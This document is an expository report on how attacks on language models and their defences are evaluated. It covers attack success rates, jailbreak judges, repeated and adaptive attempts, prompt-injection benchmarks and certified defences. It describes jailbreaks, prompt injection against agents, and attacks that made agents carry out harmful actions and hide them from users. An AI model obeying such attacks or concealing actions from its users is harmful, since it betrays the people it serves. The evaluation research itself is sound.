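One reason research on attacks predominates is that, as Carlini puts it, you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought. Zhang mentions a review of attempts to reconstruct private training data from the updates that participants share while training a model together. The review found some of these threats weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

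Zhang answers that researchers have studied several areas for years, including adversarial examples and membership inference, and that one more attack in these areas is probably worth less than a better defence. This argument is convincing for those areas but less so for agents, whose weaknesses are newer.

Zhang also argues that if the imbalance were only a feature of early exploration, it should have shrunk as the field matured, but the gap between the yearly numbers of attack and defence papers grew. This argument is weak. If a field grows tenfold, from 12 attack and 10 defence papers a year to 120 and 100, the gap widens from 2 papers to 20 while the ratio stays at 1.2. The field's subject also changed from classifiers to chat models and then to agents, and each change brought unfamiliar threats, so the field did not simply mature.

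Another objection is that weak defences mislead the people who rely on them. Carlini's example is Glaze, a tool that adds faint noise to artists' images to stop AI developers from training models on them. Carlini and colleagues showed that others could remove the protection. A later version of Glaze could not protect work that artists had already posted, because anyone might have kept a copy with the old protection. Rewarding defence research would do harm if it produced more tools of this kind. But this is a reason to test defences thoroughly before people depend on them, and the high-quality defence work Zhang asks for would have to include such tests.

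Zhang takes most seriously the objection that the shortage may lie in turning defences into products. Many published defences slow a system down, make it less accurate or require changes to hardware and working practices, so further papers may not protect anybody. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintained benchmarks and better ways for companies to share what they learn. Zhang still wants public research, because private engineering doesn't give the field shared knowledge of what works.

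That answer is reasonable, but it overlooks that a company will adopt a defence only if it wants one. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who asked why the firm should prioritise adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got past detection. They also found that only 20% of the 88 papers they read included experiments on real machine-learning systems. Research on both attacks and defences is therefore distant from practice, and changing the balance between the two would not fix that.

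The argument that the predominance of attack research is a fault is strongest where the threats are well known and another attack paper would add little. The ratio of attack papers to defence papers is not enough to show a fault, since one attack can break many defences and vice versa. Zhang also leaves open which incentives would help.

### Why studies of ordinary use may be rarer

Nobody seems to have investigated why researchers publish so little on systems in ordinary use, so the explanations that follow are conjectures.

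Attacks may be easier to publish partly because user-side claims take more data to test. Such a claim is about a proportion, for example that the shop's assistant handles at least 95% of customers' requests correctly, so one example can neither prove nor refute it. If the true figure is about 95%, a researcher needs roughly 460 conversations to estimate it to within two percentage points either way. At ten minutes each, those would take about 77 hours of participants' time. Showing that one assistant succeeds 96% of the time and another 95% would take about 6,700 conversations with each, or more than 2,200 hours in all. A researcher who only wants to show that a system can fail may stop at the first successful attack.

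The requests must also resemble what customers send. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that real users word their requests in ways no test set can fully anticipate. The shop has records of its customers' messages, but an outside researcher usually doesn't, and privacy may prevent the shop from sharing them. This could help explain why so few of the papers Strauss and colleagues examined dealt with systems after release.

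Researchers may also be put off because good service is hard to define, and there is no correct answer to check a reply's helpfulness or tone against. But it is also hard to decide whether a jailbroken model's answer is harmful, and people still publish jailbreaks. They usually have another language model judge the answers, and Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Perhaps attack researchers have been more willing to accept a rough approximation. User-side researchers can now use simulated customers as a similar approximation, as Banerjee and colleagues and Ng and colleagues both did.

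A single score may also attract researchers to attacks. An attack success rate lets them rank methods and announce a new record, a habit Rando complains about. Good service, by contrast, involves accuracy, tone, speed and consistency, and a system can improve on one while getting worse on another. This can't be the whole explanation, because user-side benchmarks can produce rankings too. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, gave each of their sixteen systems an overall success rate.

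## What an attack success rate counts and what it misses

An attack success rate can include attempts that would have gained the attacker nothing. For example, the changes made to a review may have altered its meaning, or an automated judge may have mistaken a harmless answer for a harmful one.

### The usual formula and a stricter one

To attack a classifier, testers start with the set C of texts that it labels correctly. They alter each one and count how often the classifier's label changes. Let y(x) be the true label of text x, f(x) the classifier's label, and x′ the altered version of x. The usual formula is:

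- Attack success rate = (number of texts in C for which f(x′) ≠ y(x)) ÷ (number of texts in C)

An attack success rate compares the classifier's new label with the true label of the original text, which makes sense only if the alteration left the true label unchanged. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) give the example of replacing "the movie is great" with "the movie is awful", which changes a sentiment classifier's output but is useless as an attack because the true label changes too.

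Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, count an attack as successful only if it meets three conditions:

- f(x′) ≠ y(x). The classifier gives the altered text a label other than the original true one.
- y(x′) = y(x). The alteration has not changed the true label.
- d(x′) = real. A detector, which sorts inputs into real texts and attacks, lets the altered text through.

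The stricter success rate is the number of texts in C that meet all three conditions, divided by the number of texts in C.

A detector could reduce this rate to zero by flagging every input, but that would make the system worse for legitimate users. Gupta and colleagues therefore also report the detector's false positive rate, which they call the defence failure rate.

Two further rates help explain why attacks fail. The label-altering rate is the share of texts in C whose true label the attack changed. The defence success rate is the share of texts in C for which the attack fooled the classifier and kept the true label, but the detector caught it.

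Suppose an attack on 100 correctly classified texts changes the classifier's label for 90 of them. A careful reader finds that 40 of those 90 have changed in meaning, while the other ten texts have kept theirs. So 50 texts kept their meaning but received a different label, and the detector catches 40 of these.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack success rate | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
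| Label altering rate | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Defence success rate | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Stricter attack success rate | (90 − 40 − 40) ÷ 100 | 10% |

The defence success rate understates this detector's performance. The detector caught 40 of the 50 attacks it needed to catch, or 80%, but the formula divides by all 100 texts, so even a perfect detector would score only 50% here. Measuring the defence failure rate requires a separate test on unaltered texts.

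### Five attacks under the stricter formula

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) 19 models, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, on two tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AGNews, it identifies the topic of a news story. They ran five published attacks on 100 examples from each dataset, and trained their detector to distinguish original texts from versions altered by one of those attacks, TextFooler. They used GPT-4 to decide the true label of each altered text, and estimated that it was wrong 10–20% of the time.

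When TextFooler attacked the GPT2-XL model on MNLI, its success rate was 94.9% by the usual formula and 6% by the stricter one. This case favoured the detector, which had been trained on TextFooler's output. DeepWordBug, which alters characters where TextFooler replaces words, is a fairer test because the detector had not been trained on its output. DeepWordBug's success rate was still lower by the stricter formula, by 51.5 percentage points on MNLI, the smallest fall of the five attacks, and by 20.3 points on AGNews.

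Changed meanings and the detector both contributed. On MNLI, three of the attacks changed the true label of about 40% of the texts on average, and a fourth, BAE, changed even more. The rates were lower on AGNews, at 11% to 32%, presumably because a few new words can easily reverse an inference but seldom turn a sports story into a business story. On MNLI, the detector caught 40–84% of the texts from attacks it had not been trained on, except for BAE, whose texts it missed more often. It wrongly flagged 6.61% of real inputs on MNLI and 0.83% on AGNews.

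With about 100 texts, a true rate anywhere between roughly 3% and 12% could produce the 6% figure by chance, and GPT-4's errors add to the uncertainty. One of the researchers labelled samples by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 80.0% of TextFooler's MNLI texts and 98.9% of its AGNews texts. These percentages leave out texts that the researcher could not label because they had become incomprehensible or ambiguous, which made up 35% of TextFooler's MNLI texts. The stricter formula assumes that every altered text has a true label, so it cannot properly count them.

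The low figures also don't guarantee that the systems were safe. Each attack stopped as soon as the classifier's label changed, without checking whether the text would get past the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep searching for a text that fooled both, and only an adaptive attack would test whether that search succeeds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the detector would stop a determined attacker, though it is good evidence that the usual formula exaggerated these attacks' success.

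### How people read the altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed altered texts to human readers. Few attack researchers had done this with many readers. Of the 15 attack papers the study lists, three used no human judges and only one reported using more than 20.

They ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews, then showed 378 adults a selection of the successful results mixed with unaltered reviews. The participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. The table gives the overall results and the results for five of the attacks.

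| Texts | Labelled correctly | Suspected of being altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks probably account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28%.

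Participants labelled BAE's and CLARE's texts little better than chance, but for four of the nine attacks, including FGA and IGA, their accuracy was not significantly different from that on original reviews. FGA is a faster version of the attack that Alzantot and colleagues used on film reviews, so its result broadly supports their finding that readers still saw the original sentiment. But participants suspected nearly half of FGA's texts of being altered.

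Whether this suspicion matters depends on who reads the text. A fake review meant to persuade shoppers fails if they find it odd. But if a film site summarises thousands of reviews automatically, nobody may notice the odd wording, so the attack can still work. The survey covered only English reviews of up to 50 words, and people might be more or less suspicious of longer or more formal texts.

Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. When Morris and others (2020) required attacks to preserve meaning and grammar better than usual, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

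All these results come from older work on classifiers. In jailbreak tests, the difficulty is deciding whether the model's answer is harmful, and recent studies show that testers often get this wrong.

### Attempts and requests in jailbreak tests

A jailbreak's success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked, regardless of the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts matters by re-examining a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had produced 392 answers to each request and was judged only on the most promising one, whereas the older method had produced one answer.

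If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. The online shop's testers obtained an undue refund in 15% of attempts. If each attempt independently has that chance, a customer who makes ten has about an 80% chance of getting at least one refund.

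Repeated attempts can make a jailbreak unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older model, 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% when the model answered once, and most of the jailbreaks tested in that study scored below 60% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but a new jailbreak should at least succeed more often than repeating the plain request.

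Some of those requests were not harmful, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be acceptable in two. The earlier study had treated a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models were failing to follow the policy.

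### Errors by automated judges

The automated judge that usually decides whether an answer is harmful is either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of harmless answers that it flags. With one answer per request, the success rate that testers can expect to measure is:

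- Measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Suppose the judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones. The measured attack success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. If the judge flags 76% of the second system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. The second system appears safer by 14 percentage points, although the two are equally safe.

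*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a large audit of such judges. The researchers ran five attacks on four models with downloadable weights, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that a screening judge had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of these answers (22%) harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.

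The researchers then compared four other judges with the human ratings on a set of answers that were half harmful and half harmless. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of another's. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

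An attack that makes many attempts gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. One of the five attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request. To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really were harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved that attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

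The title overstates the problem somewhat, because people rated only answers that the screening judge had already flagged. Still, a judge can be accurate overall and report a success rate that is much too high, since most of a test's answers may be plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose a test produces 900 plain refusals, which a judge classifies with 99% accuracy, and 100 doubtful answers, on which it guesses at random. Its overall accuracy is 94%. If 20 of the doubtful answers are harmful, the true success rate is 2%. The judge flags nine refusals and about 50 doubtful answers, so it reports 5.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

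The screening also left out any harmful answers that the first judge had missed. Multiplying by precision corrects for false alarms but not for missed successes, so the corrected rates may be too low.

Other studies have found judges that are better but vary widely in accuracy. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with the majority vote of human raters on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. For three chat models, 81% to 94% of the flagged answers were harmful, but the models flagged only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. For every 100 harmful answers, the classifier would therefore count about 117 successes (97.4 ÷ 0.835), while the least sensitive chat model would count six or seven.

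Judging answers is difficult partly because people can't always decide either. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 answers, chosen to include many on which automated judges had disagreed. They settled on a clear verdict for only 132. GPT-4o agreed with them on 103 of those (78%), and the safety classifier Llama-Guard on 102 (77%).

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each jailbreak. That requires people to label a sample of answers from every combination, including some that the judge marked safe. The shop can avoid much of this work when it tests for undue refunds, because its records show whether the assistant issued one. It would still need a judge, or a person, to decide whether a reply was abusive or gave dangerous advice.

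### Old failures cited as current ones

Even an accurate failure rate can mislead readers who apply it to later models. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) describes how researchers make language systems seem less capable than they are, often in reaction to hype. One of its main examples is a 2017 reading test in which Jia and Liang added material to passages, confusing models but not people. Researchers score the answers by F1, which measures how closely a model's answer matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three rows below come from Bowman, and the last gives the best results from Gupta and colleagues in 2023.

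| Model | Ordinary test | Adversarial test, harder version | Adversarial test, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| Best model in 2023 experiment | about 94 | 84 | 85 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the error (100 minus the score) fell from 61 to 31 on the harder version and from 50 to 23 on the easier one. By 2023 the errors were about 16 and 15, respectively. Yet Bowman found an award-winning 2020 paper that used the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". A smaller weakness remained in 2023, when even the best model scored about ten points lower on the harder version than on the ordinary test.

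Bowman also looked at a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing the limitations of language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dates from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. A similar check of papers from a later conference found a lag of two years. The samples are small, and Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time. But the researchers could often have run the same analysis on a newer model with little extra work, and the results might have been very different. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance and a later model, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

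Some test sets contain only examples that a particular model got wrong. That model necessarily scores zero on them, and similar models will probably do badly too, whatever their general ability. If the shop's testers again sent the 30 messages that had led to improper refunds, the assistant might fail on all 30, although its failure rate in the original test was 15%.

Bowman thinks underclaiming can backfire on researchers who want to prevent harm. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who dismiss it, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. This is a good reason to give the model and date for every reported failure. Newer models may still be insecure, because an attacker whose old method no longer works can look for another.

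Gupta and colleagues identified 14 common pairings of training and test data, meant to show whether models cope with unfamiliar text, that were no longer very difficult for the best models. Their models for spotting duplicate questions still had weaknesses, though. All were more than 89% accurate on the standard test, but they scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of a set of simple checks of basic skills.

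### The lag in current research

Researchers still tend to publish results about superseded models. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, many of them in medicine. The median age of the newest model tested was 246 days in 2023, 557 days in 2025 and 531 days in 2026. These lags are shorter than the one Bowman found, but the samples are too different to show an improvement. Of the 2026 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the model tested, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

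Slow peer review explains only part of the lag. Among journal articles with usable dates that were published after the tested model's successor came out, 81% were already behind when the journal received them. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) puts the average lag in medicine at about 18 months by mid-2026. It would have been about 33 months if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, so they are adopting newer models, but too slowly to keep up.

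In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the capability gap between the best model each paper tested and the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing. This estimate is uncertain because few papers give a test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication for the rest. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

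They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general from tests of particular models, a habit close to the one Bowman criticised. But they found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, so outdated evidence affects reports of success as well as failure.

None of these three studies measures the lag in attack research separately, but the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests how it can arise. The researchers chose models that were among the best available when people labelled the answers, and newer ones came out before publication. They expect judges to make similar mistakes with newer models but did not test this.

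## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

Measuring a defence requires attacking it. If the online shop installs a guardrail and no one tries to get past it, the shop learns only how the guardrail treats honest customers. Many evaluations use a static test, in which testers send a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. Suppose the shop replays 100 messages that once obtained refunds it didn't owe, and the guardrail blocks 98 of them. The shop now knows that those 98 messages no longer work, but not what happens when a cheat sees a message fail and tries another.

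An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat a specific defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of them failed, although most had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests.

Other studies have found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared seven defences on small language models and recorded the highest success rate that any attack achieved against each. On one model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, so a buyer who relied on the fixed-attack ranking could have chosen badly. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on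 only 40 cases, picked because they were vulnerable, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first message and 8.3–19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds and could read each reply before trying again. Some of that rise may come from repetition alone. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, and 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Separating the two effects would require a control in which the attacker made 15 attempts without seeing any replies.

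Static tests also become outdated. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's account of its tests of a model) that an attacker with 15 attempts from a benchmark of known prompt injections would succeed against the model 2.0% of the time. In September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic put the figure for Opus 5 at 4.8%. Gray Swan, the security company that runs the benchmark, had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed the set-up so that a safety classifier could pass some requests to an older model, which may have contributed to the increase.

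Gray Swan collects these attacks in public competitions. Models that the competitors targeted tend to do worse on the benchmark because the attacks were designed for them, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that the results exclude the models the attacks were designed for.

A static test is still worth running, because a failure conclusively shows that the defence is vulnerable and the test is easy enough to repeat after every change to a system.

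### What a test has to specify

A shop's claim that its guardrail stops refund fraud is too vague to test. The shop could instead test the claim that a person with one ordinary account, who knows nothing about the guardrail and sends at most 50 messages, has no more than a 2% chance of getting a refund they aren't owed. Changing the attacker's goal, knowledge or message limit, or the 2% threshold, would change the claim being tested.

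Rando and colleagues explain that in research on image classifiers, the attacker could typically change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, such as 8/255, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Because both the limit and the goal were defined mathematically, a program could search for the most damaging change, and programs found worse cases than people did.

Language models have no such limit or goal, so testers must decide which inputs count as attacks. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets harmful text back but has not found a weakness. Automated search for attacks also works less well on language models, partly because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Rando and colleagues report that human experts are still better than programs at finding the worst cases.

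Developers also update closed models without announcing it, so the system under test can change without the testers knowing. Even testers who work with the developer can be wrong about what they tested. Gray Swan found that in runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards, the model had been able to reason before answering because a default setting had changed.

A threat model should also cover what the attacker learns from each attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues object that the usual descriptions of an attacker's knowledge cover only the model, which is one component of a larger system. Users of some systems can't tell whether their input was acted on, or why. If the shop's guardrail replies "blocked as suspected fraud", a cheat learns from every failed attempt. An assistant that offers to pass the request to staff reveals much less. *Composable Trust for Language Models*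 (2026) tested a system whose answers looked ordinary whether or not planted text had affected them. The researchers gave the attacker a second language model that judged whether each attempt had worked, so that the attacker could still adapt.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the attacker was a small language model, running on a single consumer graphics card, that had up to ten attempts at each harmful request and stopped at its first success. One named classifier judged every answer, and the paper also reports how many harmless requests the defended model refused. Because the paper states the attacker's budget, readers can see how modest the attacker was.

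Attackers with the same number of attempts can differ greatly in skill. Gray Swan built a stronger version of its automated attacker, which tests coding agents for prompt injection, by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before answering, as reported by Anthropic in September 2026. The probes are a guardrail that inspects incoming material before the model acts on it.

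| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and much less safe against the stronger one, but the figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect a different model. In the stronger attacker's test, a classifier that screens for hacking-related content redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests sent to Opus 4.8 (56.87 ÷ 64) and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them all. Still, testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed Opus 4.8, the weakest part of the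 product that customers use.

Anthropic describes these tests as adaptive, but this is only partly true of the older attacker. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new models, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to the models or probes under test. An attacker who could practise against the probes might well do better.

The choice of attacker matters because any one attacker misses attacks that others find. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone. Overall success rates can also hide particular weaknesses. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4.

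A competition brings in far more attackers. In a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from its user.

The method for judging whether an attack succeeded must be independent of the defence. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case, a defence that asks a language model whether each answer is safe and withholds the ones it rejects. If the testers use the same model as their judge, the defence always gets a perfect score, because it releases only answers that the judge has already approved. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program instead checks whether the planted instruction took effect.

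### Attempts, hours and money

A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a defence that fails on the third attempt from one that fails on the three-thousandth. Testers can instead report the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts, for several values of k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025) gives this probability for three values of k, from a Gray Swan benchmark. The last column below shows what the probability would be if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

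| Attempts | Measured success | Success with equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured curve flattens, and more than a third of the cases were still unbroken after 100 attempts. Some cases are probably easy to break and others very hard, with few near the average success rate of 4.7%. So you can't predict from a single-attempt rate what a persistent attacker will achieve. A system that fails 5% of the time in every scenario will soon fail in all of them, but a system that always fails in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest will still have a 5% failure rate however long the attacker continues.

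An attack's success rate can look very different when counted by attempt and by scenario. With probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 as a coding agent but broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they were in two different scenarios out of 14. The share of attempts matters most when the operator would notice and stop an attacker after a few failures, while the share of scenarios matters more when the attacker can keep trying unseen.

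A curve also applies only to the setting in which testers measured it. VentureBeat (2026) reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model used a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, it was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later tests, so one more success would raise either figure by about seven points.

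Fable 5.1 did far better on Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for 15. At 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the most robust model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Other developers publish less. In a comparison of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks and that Google published no prompt-injection results.

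Counting attempts makes little sense when an expert may spend a day preparing one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, therefore also measures its experts' time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI says it found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have recorded only that every system failed. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly says the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

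The improvement is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies have concentrated on certain kinds of misuse, and that the team can still get other requests through in about ten minutes. Breaking the latest models takes roughly 30 minutes with some providers and five hours with others.

The time testers need to find a jailbreak depends on their skill and on what they already know. If they give up after five hours, they have learnt only that finding one takes longer than that. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took five hours to find, other people can use it in minutes.

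The shop can estimate how much a cheat would earn per hour. Suppose each attempt takes five minutes and 15% succeed, as in the shop's original test. A cheat then needs an average of about seven attempts (1 ÷ 0.15), or 33 minutes, to get a refund. Refunds are capped at £20, so the cheat can earn about £36 an hour. A guardrail that cuts the success rate to 2% raises the average to 50 attempts and lowers the earnings to less than £5 an hour, which few people would find worthwhile. But this assumes that every refund takes as much work as the first. If a cheat can reuse a message that worked, each further refund takes only five minutes, so the shop also needs a way to spot repeat claims.

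### What a certified defence proves

Effort curves depend on which attacks the testers tried, whereas a certified defence's proof covers every perturbation in its stated set.

For example, a simple classifier might add up a score for each word and label a review negative if the total is below zero. For the review "terrible acting, dull plot", the stated set allows an attacker to replace two of the words with listed synonyms.

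| Word | Score | Permitted replacements |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | −2.0 | awful (−1.8), horrific (−0.4) |
| acting | +0.1 | none |
| dull | −1.5 | boring (−1.3), slow (−0.6) |
| plot | +0.2 | none |

The original total is −3.2. Each replaceable word has three choices, so the review has nine versions, but we can cover them all without testing each one. Adding the highest score available for each word gives −0.4 + 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.7. No version can score higher than this, and it is below zero, so the classifier must label every version negative. This method saves more work on longer texts. A review with 20 replaceable words and five choices for each has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion, but the proof needs only 100 scores.

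In a neural network, words affect one another, so adding up their separate effects isn't enough. One common method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that the permitted replacements could produce. These ranges are usually too wide because they allow combinations of values that no actual text would produce. The proof can therefore fail for a review whose classification no attacker could change.

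Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Suppose this is 60%, and the strongest attack tried so far, using the same permitted changes, leaves the classifier 75% accurate. Its true worst-case accuracy is then between 60% and 75%, and a stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow the range.

The guarantee would not apply to "atrocious", which isn't on the list, or to a typo or an added sentence. A longer list covers more attacks but makes the label harder to certify. If the list included a replacement for "terrible" that scored +0.5, the highest total would be +0.2 and the proof would fail. A longer list is also more likely to include words that change the meaning. The proof shows only that the label stays the same, so if the classifier mislabelled the original review, it will mislabel every permitted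 version too.

Developers can't draw up such a list for a chat assistant, but they can sometimes prove things about the software around the language model. *Composable Trust for Language Models* proves a limit on what planted text can authorise. All 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action failed, but that result alone would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%, so the assurance comes from the proof. The paper also describes a defence that it measures but doesn't prove, which withstood 94% of static attacks and 87% of adaptive ones.

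The shop's refund cap can offer the same kind of guarantee. If the payment software rejects every refund above £20, no message to the assistant can produce a larger one, however badly it fools the model. The cap doesn't stop someone from collecting £20 many times.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about how capable an attacker a defence should withstand. Many assume an expert who knows the defence and has ample computing power. An influential paper on image classifiers by Athalye and others argued that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". On this view, a defence that works only because attackers are ignorant or poorly equipped will stop working when they improve, perhaps without the operator being warned. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) quotes the paper by Athalye and others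 in order to criticise it.

Attackers can improve quickly. The success rate that Anthropic reported for prompt injection against Opus 5 as a coding agent rose from 0.56% in July 2026 to 90.93% in September, mainly because Gray Swan had built a better attacker. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent it works on, so even a month's work on one email could be worthwhile.

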